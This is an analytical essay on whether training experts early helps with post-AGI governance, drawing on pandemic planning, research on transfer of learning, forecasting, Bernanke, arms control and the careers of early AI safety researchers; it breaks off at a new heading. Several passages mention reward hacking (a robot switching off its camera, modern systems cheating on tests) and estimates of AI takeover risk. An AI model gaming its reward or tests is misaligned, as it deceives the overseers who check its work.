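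Hallett's *Module 2 report* (2025), which covers what happened once the virus arrived, calls February 2020 "a lost month" in which all four UK governments had enough warning but did not speed up their response. By mid-March scientists were clearly advising ministers that uncontrolled spread would cause an unacceptable number of deaths, and Boris Johnson announced a lockdown on 23 March. The experts did change the decision, but late. Hallett cites a modelling estimate that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000, though this depends on how people would have behaved. She is more tentative about milder restrictions, but thinks that introducing them sooner might have shortened the lockdown or conceivably made it unnecessary.

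### First and second place

In October 2019, three months before the pandemic, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on how ready they were for an epidemic. The United States came first and Britain second, and Britain scored highest for responding quickly and limiting the spread.

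The index's creators did warn that no country was fully prepared. They mostly measured what countries had, such as laboratories, plans and trained staff, and on those measures the two countries deserved high marks. The score could not predict whether a president would listen to Kadlec, or whether a detailed plan was for the right disease. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told Hallett's inquiry that the index had proved a very poor guide to how countries actually did.

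The index may also have done some harm. Jeffrey Duchin, Seattle's public health officer and a member of the Red Dawn group, told ABC News that it might have falsely reassured Americans. Matt Hancock, who became Britain's health secretary in 2018, said officials had assured him the country was among the best placed in the world. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, Hallett found that misleading assurances from Hancock's department had made the slow start worse. A funder who consulted the index in late 2019 to see where pandemic experts could do the most good would probably have ruled out the United States and Britain.

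## Does expertise on a problem nobody has yet faced carry over when it arrives?

Britain's epidemic planners prepared for the wrong disease, but they could at least study real epidemics. Nobody has lived through a race to claim the Moon or an election in which digital minds vote. Anyone who trains for those problems now relies heavily on transfer, the carrying over of skills from one situation to another, which psychologists have argued about for more than a century.

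### Noticing that you already know the answer

In a puzzle from the 1940s, a doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before giving people the puzzle, psychologists often have them read a story with the same solution, typically about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads.

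Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) had people read such stories and then try the puzzle twice, first with no hint and then after hearing that the stories might help. The gap between the two attempts shows how often people fail to notice that something they know applies. In earlier experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, roughly a tenth of people solved the puzzle with no story, about three in ten solved it after reading one, and about three-quarters solved it once the experimenters told them to use the story.

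Nobody will give Ruth the hint. If the Moon question reaches her in 2031 as a dispute over mining claims, she will recognise it at once. But it might reach her in 2029 as a routine request to license a radio relay at the lunar south pole, with a wide safety zone that no other country may enter. She would then have to notice that the safety zone is a land claim.

Bassok and Holyoak (1989) describe evidence that people who see several examples with different subject matter pay more attention to the structure the examples share. A space governance fellow might therefore learn more from comparing the governance of the seabed, Antarctica and radio frequencies than from spending six months on lunar law alone. They also warn that transfer suffers when the new setting differs a lot from the one where people learned, and they count people's expectations about the task as part of the setting.

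Researchers disagree about how common transfer is. Some find hardly any, while others, as *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* recounts, think it is everywhere if you know where to look. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame the dispute on researchers comparing very different things. They list nine ways in which a new task can be near to or far from the old one. Three concern what a person has learned, such as whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle. The other six concern the setting, and Ruth's fellowship is far from her crisis on most of them:

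| Setting | Fellowship, 2026 | Crisis, 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Space law | Space law, robotics and Chinese politics |
| Place | Research institute | State Department |
| Time | Now | Five years later |
| Purpose | A publishable paper | A position for the president |
| Company | Mostly alone | A team, with other agencies objecting |
| Form | Forty pages | One page and a spoken briefing |

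Barnett and Ceci found good evidence of transfer under some conditions, but researchers had not tested the conditions that matter for many of the main questions. Barnett and Ceci also think it is a mistake to look for a single number for how much far transfer occurs, so their work gives no odds that Ruth's expertise will carry over. Their work suggests that a fellowship could cheaply make training somewhat more like the later work, for example by having fellows write one-page memos at two days' notice and defend them to somebody who wants a different answer.

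### Farmers and greenhouse gardeners

*Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) distinguishes routine experts, who are fast and accurate at a familiar task, from adaptive experts, who also understand why their methods work and so can change them when conditions change. An amateur who raises flowers in a greenhouse with automatic heating can become very good at it while knowing little about flowers. A farmer who has dealt with bad weather and plant disease for years has had to learn how plants behave, and can advise neighbours when something unusual happens.

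Routine skill can be narrow. The best abacus users Hatano studied could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards by picturing the beads, but their memory for letters or the names of fruit was ordinary.

Hatano and Inagaki suggest that people become adaptive experts when their tasks vary, when low stakes leave them free to experiment, and when their colleagues value understanding over speed. In one of their experiments, students who expected their translation of a letter to be evaluated spent longer looking up words but did less to work out what the letter implied.

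This supports Dafoe's preference for research as training. A fellow can try out a strange version of a treaty clause to see what happens, but a junior official drafting one can't. However, a fellow who needs a publication for the next job may play safe like the students, and a paper on lunar mining is somewhat sheltered, since no government ever rejects it. Hatano and Inagaki call the evidence for their three factors "scanty", so a funder shouldn't design a whole programme around them.

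### Hunches without feedback

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) after spending their careers on opposite sides of an argument about experts. Klein admired experts, having studied fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse. Kahneman had confidently assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army, and later learned that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

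Kahneman and Klein agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment has signs that reliably go with certain outcomes and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions, unlike people who pick stocks, and some can spot an infection before it shows up in a blood test. An earlier review they discuss found real expertise in astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges, and poor performance in court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

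An expert's confidence does little to distinguish the two groups, because a wrong hunch feels much like a right one. Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One early twentieth-century doctor was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by examining their tongues with unwashed hands.

Post-AGI problems fall far short of both conditions. A specialist in the political rights of digital minds may work for ten years without finding out whether any of their judgements were right. The only quick feedback comes from referees and colleagues, who can tell whether an argument is clever but are guessing about the same future. Such a specialist could easily come to believe, mistakenly, that they are an expert.

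Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, though, and Ruth can still reason slowly through a problem, consult others and change her mind. They also point out that experts can be skilled at some parts of a job and not others, which they call fractionated expertise. Ruth could get plenty of feedback on how treaty talks go and none on how quickly robots will cover the Moon with factories, so she should trust herself much more on the treaty talks.

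### Eighty-two thousand forecasts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, spent about two decades checking whether political experts could predict events. He asked them to rate, for example, how likely a government was to gain strength, lose strength or stay as it was. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, 284 experts made more than 82,000 forecasts, inside and outside their own fields.

Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, says that the experts did badly, others did worse, and simple statistical rules beat them all, which is a fairer summary than the common one that experts are useless. Style of thinking also mattered. Tetlock called people who explain most things by one big idea hedgehogs, and people who draw on many ideas foxes. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that foxes forecast better inside their own fields than outside them, but hedgehogs, oddly, forecast worse inside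 theirs. Knowing more seems to have given the hedgehogs more ways to defend their big idea. This should worry anyone who trains people in a new field, where one or two big ideas may be most of what there is to teach.

Econlib (2005) objected that Tetlock had asked about questions on which experts disagreed, and that his study does not show experts to be overconfident about findings they agree on. That is a good defence of economics or epidemiology, but a weaker one of space governance, which has few settled findings about a world with advanced AI.

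Some long-range forecasts are quite accurate. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, checked judgements that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives specialists 0.97 and generalists 0.89 for the 25-year nuclear forecasts. The specialists' lead was larger for longer-range forecasts.

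Kahneman and Klein were too pessimistic when they called long-term political forecasting impossible, but Tetlock and colleagues chose to study things that change slowly. For example, a country usually needs many years, special materials and large buildings to make a nuclear bomb, and specialists know what to look for. In an intelligence explosion, most of the slowness that helps forecasters would disappear. Expertise may last best on questions where AI can't speed things up much, such as how many countries will be able to reach the Moon next year.

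Experts on the risks of advanced AI can't yet settle their disagreements by looking at results. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and skilled general forecasters spent four months exchanging arguments about threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much. Better record-keeping would help a little. The funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) found that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to check, so a fellowship could at least require its fellows to write down forecasts with dates and numbers.

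### Ben Bernanke and the second Depression

People usually cite Ben Bernanke as the example of a scholar who later faced the kind of crisis he had studied. He had studied the Great Depression for more than twenty years when he joined the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in 2002. He became its chairman in February 2006, about eighteen months before the start of the worst financial crisis since the Depression.

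Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had blamed the Federal Reserve for letting the money supply collapse in the early 1930s. Bernanke added in a 1983 article that bank failures did damage of their own. Bankers know which local businesses are sound, and when a bank closes, that knowledge is lost and good businesses can't borrow. At Friedman's ninetieth birthday party in 2002, Bernanke apologised for the Fed's role in the Depression and promised, "we won't do it again."

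In 2008 Bernanke acted on both ideas. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate almost to zero by December. It lent to investment banks, insurers and companies that could no longer get short-term loans, using an emergency power it had rarely used since the 1930s. It also began buying mortgage securities on a large scale, a kind of measure he had discussed in a 2002 speech about preventing falling prices. Unemployment peaked at 10%, compared with about 25% in 1933.

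Ben Bernanke was much worse at seeing the 2008 financial crisis coming than at responding to it. In 2005 he called a nationwide fall in house prices "a pretty unlikely possibility". In March 2007 he told Congress that the trouble in subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, seemed likely to be contained. He knew better than almost anyone that a run on lenders could wreck an economy. But by then much American lending had moved to firms that were not ordinary banks. They had no deposit insurance and borrowed overnight from other institutions, so a run on them didn't involve queues of worried savers. He did not recognise the danger until the short-term lenders started to withdraw.

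This is much like the tumour puzzle, in that Bernanke knew the story and could use it very well once events had given him the hint. Even then, on 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, his committee left interest rates unchanged, partly out of concern about inflation, a decision he later called an error. The economist Laurence Ball argues that the Federal Reserve could legally have saved Lehman, though Bernanke disagrees.

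Having Bernanke as chairman probably made the American response faster and bolder, though another capable chairman would have done many of the same things. Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had worked on the Asian financial crises of the 1990s. He had never been a scholar of the Depression, yet he was at least as keen on emergency lending as Bernanke. The European Central Bank, with no Depression scholar in charge, raised interest rates in July 2008 and twice more in 2011. It also had a stricter duty to control inflation, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

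Bernanke began studying the Depression after it was over, so he and other economists could compare dozens of countries and see, for instance, that those that left the gold standard early tended to recover sooner. Ruth has no comparable past cases to study.

### The arms control theorists

Early experts on nuclear war had no direct experience to draw on, because no two countries had ever fought a nuclear war with each other. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that leaders therefore got their ideas about nuclear war from theories and abstract models, which a small American community of experts supplied. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends his article as proof that such communities can influence powerful institutions.

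Several of these experts worked at RAND, an Air Force-funded think tank, where Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers. Thomas Schelling, an economist, published *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960 and, with the political scientist Morton Halperin, *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961. Schelling and Halperin argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, and that both are safer when neither can gain by striking first.

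The theory implied that defending your own cities against missiles could make war more likely. A country that could strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left might be tempted to do so, and the enemy, knowing this, would build more missiles or fire early in a crisis. Adler records that most senior officers found the theories odd, since they seemed to imply that America should perhaps not even aim at Soviet forces.

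In 1961 the theorists began to get access to government. Jerome Wiesner, who had concluded from a government study that no defence could protect the population, became President Kennedy's science adviser. Schelling turned down a job at the Pentagon and suggested John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, McNaughton protested that he knew nothing about arms control, and Schelling offered to teach him. Halperin joined the Pentagon in 1966, still in his twenties, and two years later led much of the work on the first American proposal for talks about limiting missiles.

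In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American case against missile defence because he thought defence was moral and attack was not. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece. Adler attributes the change to an idea that American experts developed, their government chose as the basis for negotiation, and the Soviet leadership came to accept. He adds that the experts belonged to several factions that agreed on enough to oppose their rivals, so a community may not need to agree on everything to have influence.

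Critics give more weight to power and politics. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, and both governments could see that a race to build missile defences would be very expensive and might not work. The historian John Maurer argues that President Nixon used the talks to hold back the Soviet Union where it was ahead and protect American advantages elsewhere. Nixon also had weak support at home. After protests against missile defence, his own system survived the Senate in 1969 only on the vice president's casting vote. In a 1972 article, Halperin himself attributed President Johnson's earlier decision to build a small system largely to pressure from the military, Congress and the coming election.

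Power politics explains fairly well why the United States and the Soviet Union wanted an arms deal around 1972, but less well why they agreed to leave their cities largely undefended against missiles, which most generals and politicians of 1950 would have thought mad. Deterrence theorists probably supplied much of the content of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and other people decided when it would be useful. There has been no nuclear war, but nobody knows how much of that was luck, so it is still uncertain whether the theory was right. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

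Neither Schelling nor Halperin held a government post when the treaty was signed. Schelling had only advised from outside in those years. Halperin had moved to the White House in January 1969 and left that September, by which time the FBI had been tapping his phone for months on suspicion of leaks. Their ideas reached the treaty through books, seminars and colleagues who stayed in government, so the case could be used to argue for either writing papers or training people.

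The same theory also failed badly in Vietnam. Kaplan writes that in 1964 McNaughton asked Schelling how America might use bombing to send North Vietnam a message. Schelling could not think of anything the bombing could plausibly make the North stop doing, and advised that it should not go on for more than a few weeks, but it lasted more than three years. A theory about two cautious superpowers was little help in a war of national unification, but the people who held it were in office and had a reputation for understanding conflict.

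### What is likely to last

| Kind of knowledge | Feedback while learning it | Likely to carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about today's AI systems | Quick | Poorly |
| Conceptual distinctions | Very little | Well, if someone notices that they apply |
| How institutions work | Daily, for people inside | Fairly well |
| Contacts and trust | Constant | Until the people change |

Facts about current AI systems are easy to test and quickly go out of date. Pandemic planners' idea of combining weak measures likewise outlasted their knowledge of how children spread influenza. A newcomer still needs current facts to be worth hiring, but a fellowship shouldn't spend long on them.

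Conceptual distinctions last longer. Schelling's distinction between a weapon that deters and one that tempts an enemy to strike first was useful for decades, and Bernanke's account of how failing lenders hurt sound borrowers still applied when the lenders were entirely different. For Ruth, the distinction between a temporary licence and an irreversible claim might be similarly useful. Concepts can also mislead, as they did in Vietnam, and people still dispute whether AI safety theory from before 2015 suited the systems that came later.

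Concepts are also the easiest of these to write down. An official who had never met Schelling could learn the argument about missile shields from a book, and by 2031 an AI system could explain it to anyone who asked. A research fellowship that mainly teaches concepts is therefore teaching what people could most easily learn from papers instead. The trained person is still worth having if nobody else would notice that the radio licence raises the question.

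Knowledge of institutions is much harder to get from a paper. Halperin had to find a proposal that the Joint Chiefs of Staff would accept, and people learn to do that mostly by watching drafts fail. This knowledge transfers well because ministries change more slowly than technology. In a crisis, though, a president may bypass the usual process, as Kadlec found in 2020. Ruth would learn more of this in two years as a junior official than in any fellowship.

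Trust doesn't require expertise, and it can disappear suddenly. Halperin knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard, which helped him get into the White House. He was out eight months later, though he knew as much about arms control as before.

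## Where did early AI safety researchers end up?

In 2015 the people who worried about advanced AI were in much the same position as Ruth. They were preparing for systems that did not exist and had almost no way to test their ideas. Then language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, overtook the game-playing programs and imaginary robots that many of them had in mind. Several of the early researchers now run AI companies or advise governments, and people who want to train experts early often point to their careers.

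Stories about the careers of early AI safety researchers leave out the people who drifted away. A fairer test is to choose a group by something that happened early on, such as signing a paper or appearing in a photograph, and then trace every member. Hindsight still affects which papers and photographs people remember, and the groups are too small for precise percentages.

### Six authors of one paper

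*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) helped make AI safety a respectable subject among ordinary machine learning researchers. It contains little about superintelligence and describes five problems that could lead a system such as a cleaning robot to cause an accident. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter. It might switch off its camera if it earned a reward whenever it saw no mess, which is an example of reward hacking. Another problem, scalable oversight, is how to supervise a system when checking all its work is impractical.

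| Author | In 2016 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | Co-founder of Anthropic, where he studies what happens inside AI models |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | Chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley doctoral student | Head of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and OpenAI board member |
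| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford doctoral student | Berkeley professor and co-founder of Transluce, a nonprofit that examines AI systems |
| Dan Mané | Google Brain | Left to work on software that rewards contributors to online communities |

Three of the six lead or help lead AI companies, two run research organisations, and one left the field. None now works in government, though Christiano led AI safety at the US AI testing centre from 2024 until he returned to his nonprofit. Five of the six are still working on AI ten years later, and most funders would be delighted with that result among people they had backed.

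"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" probably did little to cause its authors' later success. Three of them already worked at Google Brain, one of the best AI laboratories in the world, and John Schulman had helped to found OpenAI six months before it was published. People like that were likely to do well when AI boomed. In 2017 eight Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a paper that had nothing to do with safety. Seven of the eight later founded companies and the other joined OpenAI, so the safety authors were, if anything, less likely to end up running a company.

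An interest in safety seems to have had more effect on what these researchers chose to do. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start the Alignment Research Center, and its testing team later became the evaluation group METR. Someone with his skills and no particular worry about AI would probably have stayed at a company.

### Nine people in a photograph

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was closer to a training programme. It had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic, according to Sandberg's insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). From 2018 it ran a scheme that paid promising young researchers to spend two years there. FHI hired people on contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them, which let it take chances on people. Some of its alumni's later success must therefore come from screening, one of Dafoe's five gains,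 rather than from anything FHI taught them.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 after years of conflict with the university's philosophy faculty, which stopped it from hiring in 2020. Sandberg writes that the junior researchers who left "have gone on to great things", but his history doesn't list alumni, so readers can't work out what share of them did. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* mentions some of the best known, including Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic, and Owain Evans, who helped create a widely used test of whether AI systems tell the truth.

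Sandberg's history does include a photograph of the people who launched FHI's Governance of AI Program, which later became GovAI, in 2017. There are nine of them:

- Nick Bostrom, FHI's founder, now runs a small research group of his own.
- Allan Dafoe is at Google DeepMind.
- Ben Garfinkel directs GovAI.
- Jade Leung works for the British government.
- Baobao Zhang is a political scientist at Syracuse University, where she studies public opinion about AI.
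- Carrick Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 and lost.
- Roxanne Heston had moved to CSET, the Washington think tank, by 2020.
- Tanya Singh spent five years at FHI, mostly running its operations.
- Laura Pomarius, like Heston and Singh, has no prominent public role.

| Latest known position | Six authors, 2016 | Nine people in the photograph, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading an AI company or one of its teams | 3 | 1 |
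| Government | 0 | 1 |
| University or research organisation | 2 | 3 |
| Outside the field, or no prominent role | 1 | 4 |

People without a prominent role may still be doing useful work, so the last row is not a count of failures. But Sandberg chose the photograph in 2024, when he knew how some of these careers had turned out, which makes the group look better than a typical one. Bostrom and Dafoe were the teachers. Of the seven others, one reached a post close to government decisions and another runs the institute that trains the next group. A funder should be pleased with that, but it is much less impressive than the usual list of names suggests.

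Flynn's campaign was the most direct attempt at positioning by anyone in the photograph. He had arrived at FHI with a Yale law degree and volunteered for the lowest-level office work, according to Bostrom. A political fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, spent more than $10 million supporting him in the Democratic primary. He came second, and the money may have hurt him, since it became one of the main issues in the race.

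The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, recruited people through workshops. Four people attended the first, in November 2012, and wrote a paper about how far a system of logic can describe its own beliefs. Christiano is the only one of the four who has since held a prominent post at an AI company or in government. Yudkowsky is still at MIRI, which told its supporters in 2020 that its main research effort had largely failed and now mostly campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI.

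### Dafoe, Leung and Matheny

Dafoe left GovAI for DeepMind in 2021, a year after he wrote his essay on the value of people. He told 80,000 Hours that he had already been informally advising two of the company's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. He moved because an insider understands the decisions better and can advise many more of the people making them. He thinks a lot depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals in historic moments, so it makes sense to advise them and to support those with good judgement. His team's work led to Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing extreme risks from its most advanced models.

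Dafoe's 2020 essay helps to explain the choice. He argued that people who expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly should concentrate on the few groups likely to build it and help them develop a good safety culture, while those who expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, should build expertise across many existing institutions. He wanted to do some of both, so sending everyone to AI companies would not fit his theory, though he joined one himself.

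Leung is the real person who most resembles Ruth. She helped found and lead GovAI while it was still part of FHI, then became OpenAI's governance lead. In October 2023, about a month before the first international AI safety summit, she joined what is now the UK AI Security Institute, and she later became its chief technology officer. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* records that she would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

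Leung meets all of the first four conditions, and she reached an important government post only about six years after that photograph. Her counterfactual impact is less clear. The previous adviser, Matt Clifford, was an entrepreneur without a background in AI safety, yet he played a key role in organising the summit and launching the institute. UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025) quotes him calling Leung "a major upgrade on the last AI adviser". He may have been right, but the British government had already built the most important part of its AI safety effort with help from a capable generalist.

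Jason Matheny worked at Oxford, where he was associated with FHI, and at the World Bank before he became director of IARPA, the research agency for American intelligence services. While there, he co-led the national AI research plan that the White House published in 2016, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*. He founded CSET in 2019 and later led White House policy on technology and national security. He became head of RAND in July 2022, according to the U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023).

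Matheny's doctorate is in applied economics and much of his early work was on public health, so he can't have got the job at IARPA for his expertise in AI. He was concerned about catastrophic risks, which he had written about in 2007, and had a reputation for running things well. He left the White House three months before the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but Saif Khan, who had written much of CSET's research on the chip industry, had followed him into government and stayed longer. In this case a think tank produced both the research and officials who knew it, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

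### Did they need to know about AI safety?

Some early technical ideas were very useful after language models became dominant. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and three others published an early version of what people now call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person looks at two attempts by an AI system and says which is better. A second program learns to predict these judgements, and the system practises until that program gives it high scores. A good backflip is hard to define with a formula, but a simulated robot learned to do one this way from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

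Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer either, so OpenAI could use the same method to turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT. Reward hacking and scalable oversight have also become more important since 2016, because modern systems cheat on their tests and do more work than people can check. An official who had read "Concrete Problems" in 2016 would have had a head start on these problems, even though the paper's example was a cleaning robot.

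Other early work did not last as well. MIRI's mathematics of ideal reasoning had little to do with systems that learn from text. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the 2016 problems with real uses of AI and found difficulties that the original framework did not cover. The framework defines an accident as harm that the designer neither intended nor expected. That definition excludes harm done by a system that works exactly as its owner wants, such as an army of obedient robots serving a dictator.

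RLHF and reward hacking lasted because they came with experiments, or at least with a failure that a programmer could recognise. This partly contradicts the idea that concepts outlast technical knowledge. The most abstract concepts in early AI safety had mixed results, while the group's most influential product was a method that someone had made work on a toy robot.

In governance, mostly general ability and standing seem to have lasted, plus one practical idea, that developers should test new models for dangerous abilities. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which Leung, Garfinkel, Dafoe and Christiano wrote with others, argued for this in May 2023. Leung joined the UK institute five months later, and such tests became its main work. She could have had this idea without six years of research, but she needed to know the few dozen people who could make it work.

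### Five days in November 2023

The clearest test of whether such people can change a decision came at OpenAI. A nonprofit board controlled the company, with a stated duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Four directors made the decision. Helen Toner was director of strategy at CSET and had studied AI policy for years. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur with ties to GovAI. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and had recently begun co-leading a team with Leike on controlling superintelligence. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora.

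Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, announced by Monday that it would hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go with him. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in removing Altman. By late Tuesday the two sides had agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

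Toner and McCauley had learned useful things, stayed in the field and held the right positions. On paper, the board had full authority to fire Altman. But it could not build AI without the staff, and most of them wanted him back. Many also stood to lose money, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The directors had warned almost nobody and gave hardly any explanation, even to employees, so they could not win people over in the few days that mattered.

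People still disagree about how far Altman's dismissal was a dispute about safety. A law firm hired by the new board reported in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that she and other directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. On her account, the breakdown of trust was also a safety problem, because the directors couldn't oversee safety if they couldn't trust what he told them.

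Knowledge of AI risk hardly helped the directors that weekend. They needed allies among the senior staff, and they needed to know how companies behave when a popular boss is fired, which a corporate lawyer could have told them. Training for such boards should probably spend less time on superintelligence and more on how directors have won and lost fights with chief executives.

In 2023 Anthropic tried to protect formal power more carefully by setting up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. Matheny and Christiano were among the first five trustees, but the same few people were in demand for so many posts that they could not stay in all of them. Matheny left within months to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in 2024 when he joined the US government.

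In September 2026 Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee. The board has new members and a new legal structure since it lost to Altman. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Two months later he argued in an interview that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now." Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen.

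Christiano knows far more about the technical problem than the directors of 2023 did, and he has made his views public before any crisis, so they will not surprise the staff. But he has only one seat on the board, and a company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up.

### Did safety-minded founders speed up the race?

People who worried about AI also helped start the companies now competing to build it. Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference in 2011, when DeepMind was new. Altman praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, which presented itself as a safer alternative to leaving AI to Google. Amodei, Olah and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that took safety more seriously. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had perhaps "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" by getting many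 people interested in it.

Amodei's career is central to the critics' case. He trained as a physicist and worked on speech recognition at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, where he noticed how reliably systems improved as they got bigger. At OpenAI he led the research that produced GPT-3, a language model about a hundred times larger than the one before it, and he helped write a 2020 paper showing that such improvements were predictable. Predictable gains gave competitors a reason to spend more on bigger models. RLHF then made the models pleasant enough to sell. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google and others rushed to respond.

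Anthropic's founding added another team to the race to build powerful AI, which FHI researchers had warned could be dangerous. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of such a race, in which adding a team can make a disaster more likely. Sandberg sums up its result as showing that a winner-takes-all contest can push teams to favour haste over prudence.

The founders reply that powerful AI was coming anyway, so it is better to have careful people among those who build it. Anthropic made this case in a 2023 statement, saying that serious safety research needs access to the most advanced models and that it had held back an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 to avoid speeding up the competition. Amodei also talks about a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety measures. Anthropic published a policy for managing extreme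 risks in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

Christiano has defended RLHF in a similar way. He argued in 2023 that others would soon have found something like it, and that researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could study harder problems.

As an academic, Dafoe studied whether anybody controls technological change. He told 80,000 Hours that technology only makes things possible, while military and economic competition forces people to pursue them. If he is right, the founders probably changed the timing of the race by less than critics think. But his argument counts against the founders too, because competition strong enough to make the race inevitable would limit how careful any one company could be. A company that can rewrite its own safety policy will be under pressure to do so when it falls behind.

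The charge is stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic, at least for the start of the race. Google had invented the transformer and had a capable chatbot by 2021, but kept it from the public. This suggests that the technology was coming whatever OpenAI did, but that the public contest might have begun later without OpenAI. Anthropic waited in 2022, but it has competed hard since then, and a company that needs billions of dollars from investors can't wait very often.

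Working inside these companies has at least not stopped people from expressing doubts. evhub (2025) adapted a document for Anthropic staff into a public post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. In it, evhub describes current language models as pretty well aligned but later ones as a serious worry, and thanks Olah and Leike for their comments. Critics could reasonably answer that the company kept building more powerful models anyway.

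Christiano co-wrote "Concrete Problems", worked on RLHF, and has held posts in a company, a nonprofit and the government, so he has perhaps the best view of the whole story. His risk estimates suggest how he thinks it is going. In September 2026 he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. By November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. If a decade of placing people like him had gone as well as its supporters hoped, his estimate should be lower, though it might have been even higher without those people.

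A funder can't judge a training programme by counting successful careers. Suppose a programme had trained thirty people in 2014, including Amodei, and the others had done modest, useful work. Almost all of its impact would come through Anthropic, so whether it had done good or harm would depend on whether the world is safer with Anthropic in the AI race.

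## Which roles will hold decision-making power during rapid AI progress?

Dario Amodei matters so much in judging the early AI safety field because he became a chief executive, and a chief executive can hold back a model on the day they decide to. Few jobs carry that much power over AI, and some that sound important carry very little. A funder who wants to place people close to decisions needs to know what each job lets its holder decide, how fast, and who can remove them.

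### What each job lets its holder do

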